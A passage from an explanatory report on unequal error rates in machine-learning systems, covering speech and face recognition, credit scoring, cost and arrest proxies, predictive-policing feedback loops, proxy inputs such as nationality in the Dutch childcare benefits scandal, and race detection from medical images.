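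By the time of a follow-up audit in 2019, the vendors named in *Gender Shades* had updated their products and greatly reduced the gaps in error rates, especially for darker-skinned women. The original error rates therefore did not reflect an inherent difficulty in the faces, and they do not describe the companies' current products.

More recent tests of other software still show large gaps between men and women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on AI-generated faces. One of them, DeepFace, correctly classified at least 98.5% of male faces. On one set of images, it correctly classified 68.7% of "happy" female faces and only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones. Generated faces don't depict real people, so these figures may not apply to photographs. Classifying gender is also a different task from the face searches police run, where the choice of threshold matters as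 well.

The photograph collections that researchers use are still unbalanced. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) audited several of them in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, using an automatic classifier with a ten-point skin-tone scale. They found substantial imbalances in CelebA, the source of the hair-colour tests described earlier, and in VGGFace2, another widely used collection.

### Speech recognition

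The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which points to pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples, compared with under 2% of the white speakers'. Koenecke suspected that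 the training data consisted largely of white Americans' speech.

Systems have improved a lot since then, and the size of the gap now varies between them. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller differences for products from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. But the tests date from 2022 and used only four speakers from each ethnic group, who read single words in a fixed phrase. The gap between African American and white speakers was 10 points for Apple and Google, 2 points for Amazon and zero for IBM.

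*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent retest. It tested nine models that anyone can download on Fair-Speech, a collection of short recordings from 593 people. Black speakers had the highest word error rate with every model, and the difference from white speakers was statistically significant for all but OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3.

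| Test | Systems | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Five commercial systems, average | 35% | 19% |
| Scott and colleagues | Four commercial systems, average | 20% | 15% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Whisper-large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% |

The three studies used different recordings, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of the nine models, but that rate was still three times its rate for white speakers. Whisper's error rates for the two groups were closer, mainly because it did worse than Qwen on white speakers. Qwen is better for Black speakers when judged by error rate, and Whisper when judged by the ratio between groups, but somebody who needs an accurate transcript would presumably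 choose Qwen.

The cause of the gaps on Fair-Speech is also in some doubt. Ginjala and colleagues write that everyone read the same sentences, which would rule out differences in wording. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes the recordings as commands that people spoke without reading. If that is right, word choice could account for part of the gaps.

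Poor recording conditions and compressed models can widen the gaps. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the word error rate of a small version of Whisper more than quadrupled for African-accented speech but barely changed for Canadian speakers. The effect did not keep growing with longer silences. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) examined speech models after pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it needs less computation. Before pruning, one model had word error rates of 36.3% for Black speakers and 23.3% for white speakers. As pruning increased, the gap grew from 13 percentage points to 20. It shrank only at the most extreme setting, when the transcripts had become useless for everyone.

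Word error rates don't measure a system's confidence, but some errors appear in a transcript with no sign of uncertainty. Whisper-large-v3 inserted almost one extra word for every ten that Indian-accented speakers said. Many of these insertions were obvious repetitions, but others produced fluent sentences with a new meaning. For example, the model turned a remark about growing sea monkeys into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which a reader without the recording would have no reason to question.

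Such mistakes matter more as hospitals start using speech recognition to write their notes. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, compared how four systems transcribed Black and white patients talking with nurses who visited them at home. All four did significantly worse for Black patients, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI note-taking in nursing. The differences were largest for emotional and social language. If a hospital later trained a model on such notes, the training data would be noisier for Black patients.

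#### Whether more speech data closes the gap

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, most of them featuring people who speak English as a second language. For each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between Southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English.

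The gap narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. The other gaps may also have narrowed, since a moderate decline could easily go undetected with just 16 systems. But from one generation to the next, results for a minority accent sometimes got worse by as much as 65 points, while those for the standard accents remained good. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took any account of accent diversity, so a developer could easily miss worsening results for a minority accent.

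The content of the training data seems to matter more than the size of the model. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five older or smaller systems on conversations in African American English. The smallest, a version of Whisper, had the lowest word error rate, at 28.5%, and was trained on much more data, from more diverse sources. Two systems trained on different amounts of a single collection, GigaSpeech, scored 56.4% and 55.3%, so more of the same data barely helped. There was no white comparison group, so these figures don't measure the racial gap.

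Targeted data has produced clearer gains. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a dialect classifier to select recordings of African American English, then continued training a speech recogniser on them. The recogniser's error rate on that dialect fell by 7.7% in relative terms, and the disparity with mainstream American English shrank by 38.9%.

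### Thin credit files

In lending, the main shortage is of information about each person. A credit score summarises someone's record of borrowing and repayment, so it has little to go on for people who have had few loans. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied how this affects US mortgage applicants, using the credit records of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017.

Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson counted applicants as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line in the next two years. They then measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had separated those who defaulted from those who did not. Its AUROC, a measure of this separation, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for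 everyone else. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, so they will have put some people in the wrong group.

#### Why a better model did not help

To test whether the scoring formula was at fault, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each person's credit file. They tried a simple statistical model and two more flexible kinds. They also trained separate models for each group and reweighted the data so that each group counted equally. None of this meaningfully changed the gap in accuracy.

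In the two-group example, separate estimates for each group removed most of the minority's excess error. Separate estimates did not help here because the same facts predicted default in much the same way for each group. The models were already using roughly the right patterns, but some people's files contained too little information for accurate predictions.

AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. The score also worked less well for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage, and both were more common among minority and low-income applicants. Differences like these accounted for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps.

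The remaining gap was concentrated among people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson thought payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, might explain it, but adding data on those loans made no difference. Another possible explanation is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

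#### How noise turns into rejections

A lender who knows that a score is noisy should give it less weight and rely more on the average for similar applicants. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, where the score is the lender's only information about an individual:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

w = 1 / (1 + variance of the noise / variance of true creditworthiness)

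Suppose that true creditworthiness has a standard deviation of 1, and that two equally creditworthy applicants are each 2 points above their group's average. If the noise in the first applicant's data has a standard deviation of 1, then w is 0.5 and the lender's estimate will typically be 1 point above average. If the noise in the second applicant's data has a standard deviation of 2.2, w falls to 0.17 and the estimate will typically be only 0.34 points above average. A lender who required 0.5 points above average would usually approve the first applicant and reject the second.

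Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They calculated that making the scores equally precise would raise the approval rate for minority applicants by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of that increase would come from fewer rejections of people whom a fully informed lender would accept. These results depend on simplifying assumptions, including bell-shaped distributions of risk and perfect competition between lenders, so the exact numbers are less certain than the existence of the gap in accuracy.

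Noise can also make credit scores overconfident. Among minority and low-income applicants, a given difference in score corresponded to a smaller difference in actual default rates, so the scores exaggerated how much risk varied within these groups.

To fix this, lenders would need more information about each person rather than records of more borrowers of the same kind. There is some evidence that this helps. In a simulation where lenders could see only credit scores, and not details such as income or deposit size, the gap in mistaken rejections grew. The problem also tends to sustain itself, because someone who can't get a loan now will have no repayment record to show when they next apply.

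### When balanced data helps and when it doesn't

Balancing a training set means including equal numbers from each group, or giving the groups equal weight. In the two-group example, this would change the shared estimate from 0.22 to 0.40. The minority's error would fall from 0.38 to 0.20, but the majority's would rise from 0.02 to 0.20, so the estimate would be inaccurate for both groups. Balancing helps much more when a model can fit both groups and only lacks examples of one, as in the X-ray experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues.

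Even with X-rays, balancing the training data does not remove every gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, ran a similar experiment with one image per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, networks trained on the NIH images always did better on men, even when every training image came from a woman. Networks trained on CheXpert, another large collection, always did better on women.

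Anatomy does not easily explain a reversal like this. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of each image did not close the gap, which counts against some researchers' suspicion that breast tissue obscures the lungs. Whichever collection the networks were trained on, they showed a large gap only when Weng and colleagues tested them on NIH images. That suggests a problem with the NIH images or their labels. The software that extracted those labels from doctors' reports made many mistakes.

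Chest drains, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, may partly explain the reversal through the shortcut described earlier. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that among NIH patients with the condition, 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women had a drain. A network that used the drain as a shortcut would therefore miss the condition more often in women. In CheXpert, drains were equally common among men and women with a collapsed lung. Among patients without one, drains were more common in men (23.0%) than in women (14.7%), so the same shortcut would produce more false alarms for men. This pattern fits the reversal but does not prove that the networks relied on drains. Training on equal numbers of men and women would not remove such a shortcut.

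Women do not always get worse results than men. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* found that detecting the disease from brain scans worked better for women.

Balancing the training data can also make a model's confidence less useful. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, trained networks to classify skin lesions in patients over and under 60. Their ordinary training set had 8,260 images from the older group and 10,892 from the younger. A balanced set, with 7,251 images from each group, narrowed the accuracy gap, but accuracy fell for both groups.

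The researchers then discarded the networks' least certain predictions. This narrowed the gap for the network with ordinary training, because it tended to be less certain about the group on which it made more mistakes. But it widened the gap for the network with balanced training. That network's errors were more evenly split between the groups overall, but its confident errors fell more heavily on one group.

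This test compared age groups. Results for men and women were similar, but the test did not cover ethnicity or skin colour. The balanced version also had about a quarter fewer images, so the test cannot separate the effect of balance from that of a smaller training set. In the CelebA experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, discarding most of the majority's images helped the worst group because the network had been learning a misleading shortcut from them. Where the majority's images contain mostly useful information about the disease, discarding them loses that information, and collecting new images from the smaller group is likely to work better.

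## When the model is trained to predict a stand-in for what matters

Better data helps a model predict its labels, but that is little use if the labels record the wrong thing. Hospitals do not record how much help each patient needs, and police do not know about every crime, so developers train models on recorded data such as spending or arrests. Such a stand-in, called a target proxy, produces unequal errors when its relationship to the quantity it replaces differs between groups.

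### Why calibration to the label is not enough

For each person:

recorded label = true outcome + error

If the errors average zero in every group, they make the data noisier but do not systematically favour anyone. If the average error differs between groups, even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong about the true outcome. Among people with a score of s, a calibrated model's labels average s, so for each group:

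average true outcome = s − average error

Suppose the true outcome is the cost of the care a patient needs. In group A, recorded spending matches need. In group B, it falls $2,000 short on average, because patients have trouble getting appointments. Among patients with predicted spending of $10,000, the average need is then $10,000 in group A and $12,000 in group B. A programme that admits everyone with predicted spending above $10,000 will tend to accept someone from group A who needs $10,500 of care and turn away someone from group B who needs $11,000. A larger training set would make the predictions of spending more precise, but it would not remove the $2,000 gap between spending and need in group B.

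With yes-or-no outcomes, the error often consists of missed cases. If the records capture a share r of the true cases and contain no false ones:

true risk = score / r

Suppose r is 80% in one group and 40% in the other. A calibrated score of 20% then means a true risk of 25% in the first group and 50% in the second. At that score, the model predicts "no" with 80% confidence for both groups, and 80% of those predictions match the records. But only 75% are actually correct for the first group and 50% for the second. The model is overconfident by 5 percentage points for the first group and 30 for the second, and no audit that relies on the same records can detect either error.

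### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented example is the hospital programme for patients with complex health needs. Its commercial algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. By industry estimates, US health systems were applying tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

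Cost was a reasonable choice in some ways, because sicker patients generally cost more, insurers record spending carefully, and one aim of the programme was to save money. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

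All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that discrimination and distrust of the health system may also contribute. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

The resulting gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score also appeared in laboratory tests and blood pressure readings, so it was not just due to how doctors record diagnoses. At a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

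#### Who would qualify instead

The researchers estimated how many patients this affected by simulating a fairer list. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure shows how many sicker Black patients the programme was passing over. It is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because the simulation never replaced a White patient with a sicker White patient, whereas a new algorithm often would.

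A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the label they predicted, and examined the patients each ranked above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
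| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. That group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, but more of its patients' illness, than the group selected by total cost. Even switching to a different measure of cost changed the share of Black patients substantially.

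Doctors decided whether to enrol patients below the automatic threshold, but their decisions corrected the original scores only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with the same scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the model to predict a combination of health and cost, with the same inputs and training method, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

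### Two reasons for the gap

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish patients' records, so they released synthetic records generated from the real ones. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues used these data in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) to look for where the score goes wrong. They first converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions so that they could compare it directly with patients' health.

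On average, the converted score was very accurate, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient when the actual figure was 1.36. The researchers then grouped patients with similar predictors of illness, such as past diagnoses and test results, into five sets and found errors in all five. In the sickest set, which contained about a third of the records and consisted mainly of people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions. In the four healthier sets it was too high, by between 0.19 and 0.72. These errors cancelled out in the overall average. When the researchers sorted patients a second way, they found a larger error among the 3% with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions, for whom the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the actual figure was 7.7.

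The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of this gap arose because the set where the score was too low for everyone contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Even if the score had made the same error for every patient in that set, Black patients would have been worse off on average.

But there was also a gap between Black and White patients within the same set. In the sickest set, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Modenesi and colleagues detected such a gap in three of the five sets.

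The gap within sets seems to matter more. If the four healthier sets are treated as one, concentration accounts for only about 0.2 of the overall gap of 0.65. The calculation is rough, and the sets are broad. Black patients may be sicker than White patients even within the sickest set, in which case some of the gap there is concentration on a finer scale.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy because raising the scores of the sickest patients would help both groups, and Black patients more often, but would leave a gap between Black and White patients with similar medical histories. Modenesi and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or illness, and predicting illness reduced both problems. The illness model had no detectable error in any set of patients with similar histories and no detectable racial gap within any set, although an overall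 gap of 0.13 conditions remained.

In the same comparison, the model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, so a label that puts Black patients at a disadvantage can favour women. The difference was much smaller, at 0.11, for the original commercial score. All these results come from the synthetic records, and the figures for real patients may differ.

### Arrests as a stand-in for offending

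A hospital can switch from predicting cost to predicting illness because it has records of both. Courts can't make a similar switch because they want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, and many crimes are never discovered. Tools such as COMPAS therefore learn to predict a new arrest instead. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that courts and prisons in many countries use such predictions, and that even the best models are right only about 70% of the time over one or two years.

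A model that predicts arrests accurately can still be wrong about how likely different groups are to offend. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites an example from a 2024 paper by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area, where a larger share of offences lead to arrest. That person has probably committed fewer offences than the other and is less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model would therefore make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

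Many tools also use past arrests as an input, adding up points for earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Using a simplified model, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows how this can cause more false alarms in a heavily policed community, even if its members are no more likely to offend. They collect more points because they have more contact with the police.

Developers sometimes call a tool objective because it gives the same score to two people with the same age, gender, and arrest record. They are assuming that an arrest record means the same thing for everyone.

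### How far arrests misstate offending

The size of the problem depends on how much the chance of arrest differs between groups, and researchers disagree about that. Evidence of racial bias is strongest for drug offences. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. Black and White people are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, yet police arrest Black people for possessing it at about twice the rate of White people. Officers find most drug offences by looking for them, so the number they record depends heavily on where they look.

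Violent crime is more contentious. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, reports that Black people made up 33% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes in the United States and 13% of the population. Some criminologists think arrests for violence reflect real offending fairly well. They point out that victims' descriptions of offenders roughly match the racial make-up of arrests, and that police have less discretion over arrests for violent crime.

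*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
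| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

Most of the racial difference in these figures comes from where the crimes took place, although at face value they suggest that arrests understate violent offending by Black people relative to White people, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders but only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate produced a large racial gap statewide.

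Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Neither explanation means that officers treat Black suspects leniently. In an earlier study of similar data, incidents were less likely to lead to an arrest when the offender was Black. But when a Black person and a White person committed a crime together, the Black offender was slightly more likely to be arrested.

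The data also cover only crimes known to police and don't show which arrests were wrongful. When Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race, the direction of the effect depended on which incidents they included. They conclude that arrests are an unreliable measure even of violent offending. For example, a model trained on arrests would severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because only about a quarter of the reported rapes led to an arrest.

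*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that arrests for violence are racially biased as well. It cites research that found no higher rate of violent crime among Black people after adjusting for factors such as poverty, neighbourhood crime rates and policing. But several of those factors concern why people offend, and the accuracy of arrests as a label depends only on whether they match the offences people actually commit.

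On balance, there is good evidence that arrests exaggerate the difference in drug offending between Black and White people. For violent crime, the evidence does not support uniformly adjusting the racial gap in arrests up or down. Many tools predict whether someone will be arrested for any offence, so the error in their scores depends on the mix of offences and on local policing.

### Selective labels

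Sometimes a label is accurate but exists only for certain people. A lender must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) notes that hiring algorithms get feedback only on people employers hired, and that reoffending is known only for released prisoners. Researchers call these selective labels because earlier decisions determine which cases have them.

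Selective labels can make a model overconfident when the earlier decisions relied on information the model lacks. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files. Loan officers meet them all and approve the 50 who seem most reliable, of whom 5 default. Of the other 50, 15 would have defaulted. A model trained on the approved loans learns that people with this file repay 90% of the time. If the lender replaces the officers with the model, the model will predict repayment with 90% confidence for all 100 applicants, but only 80 would repay. A test on past loans would not reveal the problem, because those records also lack outcomes for the applicants the officers rejected.

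The effect on each group depends on how the officers treated its applicants. If the officers approved only the safest minority applicants, the model will be especially overconfident about the rest. If they approved almost no one from a group, the model will have little data about that group to learn from.

The missing labels also hide mistaken rejections more than mistaken approvals. When a lender approves someone who can't repay, the default goes on record. When it rejects someone who would have repaid, there is no repayment record to correct the model. Blattner and Nelson partly got around this by looking at rejected applicants' other debts.

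In medical data, missing labels often become wrong labels, because an untested patient's records look like a healthy patient's. The diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses had this problem.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Selective labels become more harmful when a model's own predictions determine which labels it gets next. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police send patrols there. If the patrols find crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the next forecast will be higher for the same places.

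Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined this in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-White, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

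The researchers then gave Oakland's police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor of such software. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would increase the crimes police recorded in the targeted places by 20%. Each day they added these crimes to the records and reran the algorithm. Its forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. The algorithm grew more confident because of records its own forecasts had produced.

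The Markup (2021) points out that this simulation did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Critics also objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the simulation focused on drugs because health surveys provide an independent measure of drug use. Lum added that the feedback loop does not depend on the estimates of where users live, because it would make even initially accurate records unrepresentative.

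#### Why a small difference can take over

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a mathematical model of one police officer and two areas, A and B. The balls in a single urn represent the crime records for both areas.

1. Each day, the officer draws a ball at random, visits the area it names and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball for that area.
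3. The next day's draw uses the updated urn.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the urn model does not reliably settle on equal visits to each. The long-run share of visits to each area depends on the initial records and on luck.

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would mean sending the officer to B 52.4% of the time. But if x is the current share of visits to B, then:

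B's share of new records = 0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

When x is 50%, B receives 52.4% of the new records. When x reaches 52.4%, B receives 54.8%. B's share of the new records is always higher than its share of the visits, so x keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that x approaches 100%, and the officer almost stops visiting A.

Crimes that residents report greatly reduce the distortion, because they enter the records regardless of where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of the visits in this example, close to the correct 52.4%. The distortion is larger when crime rates differ more or when discovered crimes count for more. This result assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably, which is doubtful if some communities trust the police less.

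The researchers also proposed a correction. If the officer spends 90% of days in one area and 10% in another, the software should discard 90% of the crimes discovered in the first area and 10% of those discovered in the second. In their simulations, this made patrols match the true crime rates on average, although PredPol's forecasts still fluctuated a lot.

#### A trial in Los Angeles

The best evidence from actual policing is more reassuring, though limited. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a patrol map drawn up by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analyst's. Officers made about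 twice as many arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but those places also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

The Markup describes this trial as research by PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had their own biases, so it can't show whether either produced fair arrests. The forecasts covered burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues warn that there may be reason for pessimism if police use the same methods with arrest records or with crimes where officers have more discretion. The simulations found the strongest feedback under those conditions.

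## When inputs reveal race, class or origin

Even with a corrected label, a model can discriminate through its inputs. In the Oakland simulation, the policing algorithm did not use race, but location acted as a proxy for it. Organisations often delete race, sex or nationality from their data to prevent discrimination, but the remaining inputs usually contain enough information to recover much of what they deleted.

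### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

Suppose an employer's records don't mention which of two equally large groups, A and B, an applicant belongs to. They do contain 25 yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they live north of the river or played a certain sport at school. Each fact is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and within each group the facts are unrelated to one another. One fact is a poor guide to someone's group, but a majority vote among many facts is a good one:

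| Number of facts | Correct guesses about group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Now suppose that the applicants from both groups were equally qualified, but past managers accepted 60% of group A and 40% of group B. None of the 25 facts influenced the managers. A model that learns to predict their decisions will still find the facts useful, because they reveal the group:

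score = 0.6 × probability of group A + 0.4 × probability of group B

Anyone whose facts point towards group A scores above 50%. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 50%, it will interview 85% of group A and 15% of group B. The gap between the groups was 20 percentage points in the managers' decisions and is 70 in the model's, although the model's data didn't include anyone's group.

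Deleting the two most suspicious facts would barely help, because guesses about a person's group based on the other 23 would still be right 84% of the time. Real inputs share some of the same information, so 25 of them would reveal less than in this example, but real datasets often have hundreds.

Some inputs reveal a lot on their own. In the 1980s, an admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London followed the pattern of earlier decisions and marked down women and applicants with foreign-sounding names. It may have excluded as many as 60 people a year. Companies can also infer group membership deliberately. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Facebook used algorithms to assign its users an "ethnic affinity", which advertisers could use to exclude people from seeing their ads. Facebook later removed these categories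 for housing, credit and job ads. Even a patient's vital signs can be enough for a model to learn race or ethnicity, according to Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*

Deletion can also make predictions worse, as it did for Asian patients in the diabetes model.

### Stand-ins and relevant inputs

An input can be correlated with group membership and still be a legitimate thing to consider. One way to check is to see whether it predicts the outcome among people from the same group. In the hiring example, it doesn't. Managers accepted 60% of group A on both sides of the river, so the applicant's address is useful only as a clue to group membership. In symbols, such an input satisfies:

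P(outcome | input, group) = P(outcome | group)

A typing test for a typist's job would probably pass this check, because faster typists do the job better whichever group they belong to, even if average speeds differ between groups.

Many relevant inputs also reveal race, class or origin. A home insurer can use a postcode to estimate flood risk, but the postcode may also indicate the owner's ethnicity. The check also depends on having the right label. Neighbourhood can help predict arrests without being relevant to whether someone will commit a crime. An organisation that has deleted group membership from its records can't run the check.

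Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union makes a similar distinction. In areas such as employment, it is generally unlawful to decide on the basis of race or to deliberately use something else as a substitute for it. A neutral criterion that puts one group at a disadvantage may be lawful if it is justified. Under US employment law, the criterion must be job-related and consistent with business necessity, and under EU law it must be an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

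The ethical question is harder, because a relevant input may reflect past unfairness. A short credit history, for example, may result from earlier rejections.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents advances towards the cost of childcare and reclaims the money from those not entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model to score each application's risk of error. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

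One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, which many foreign nationals have and which officials could have checked directly.

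The wider scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. Small paperwork mistakes could lead to a demand to repay a whole year's benefits or more, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who reviewed high-scoring applications received no information about why the model had flagged those applications. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

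The model was only one of the causes. Harsh repayment rules turned minor errors into large debts, and officials also started fraud investigations without the model. The case therefore shows that an agency used nationality as a risk factor more clearly than it shows how many errors the model added. Removing nationality from the model would have ended the most obvious violation, but low income also raised an applicant's risk score, and people with a migration background in the Netherlands have lower incomes on average. Amsterdam later faced the same difficulty when it tried to build a fair welfare model.

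### Race in medical images

An organisation can at least delete the race column from its records. An X-ray has no such column, and radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, then tested them on images from the same hospitals and from others. The table gives the AUROC for predicting race, where random guessing would give 0.5.

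| Information available to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scan | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without an image | 0.64–0.65 |
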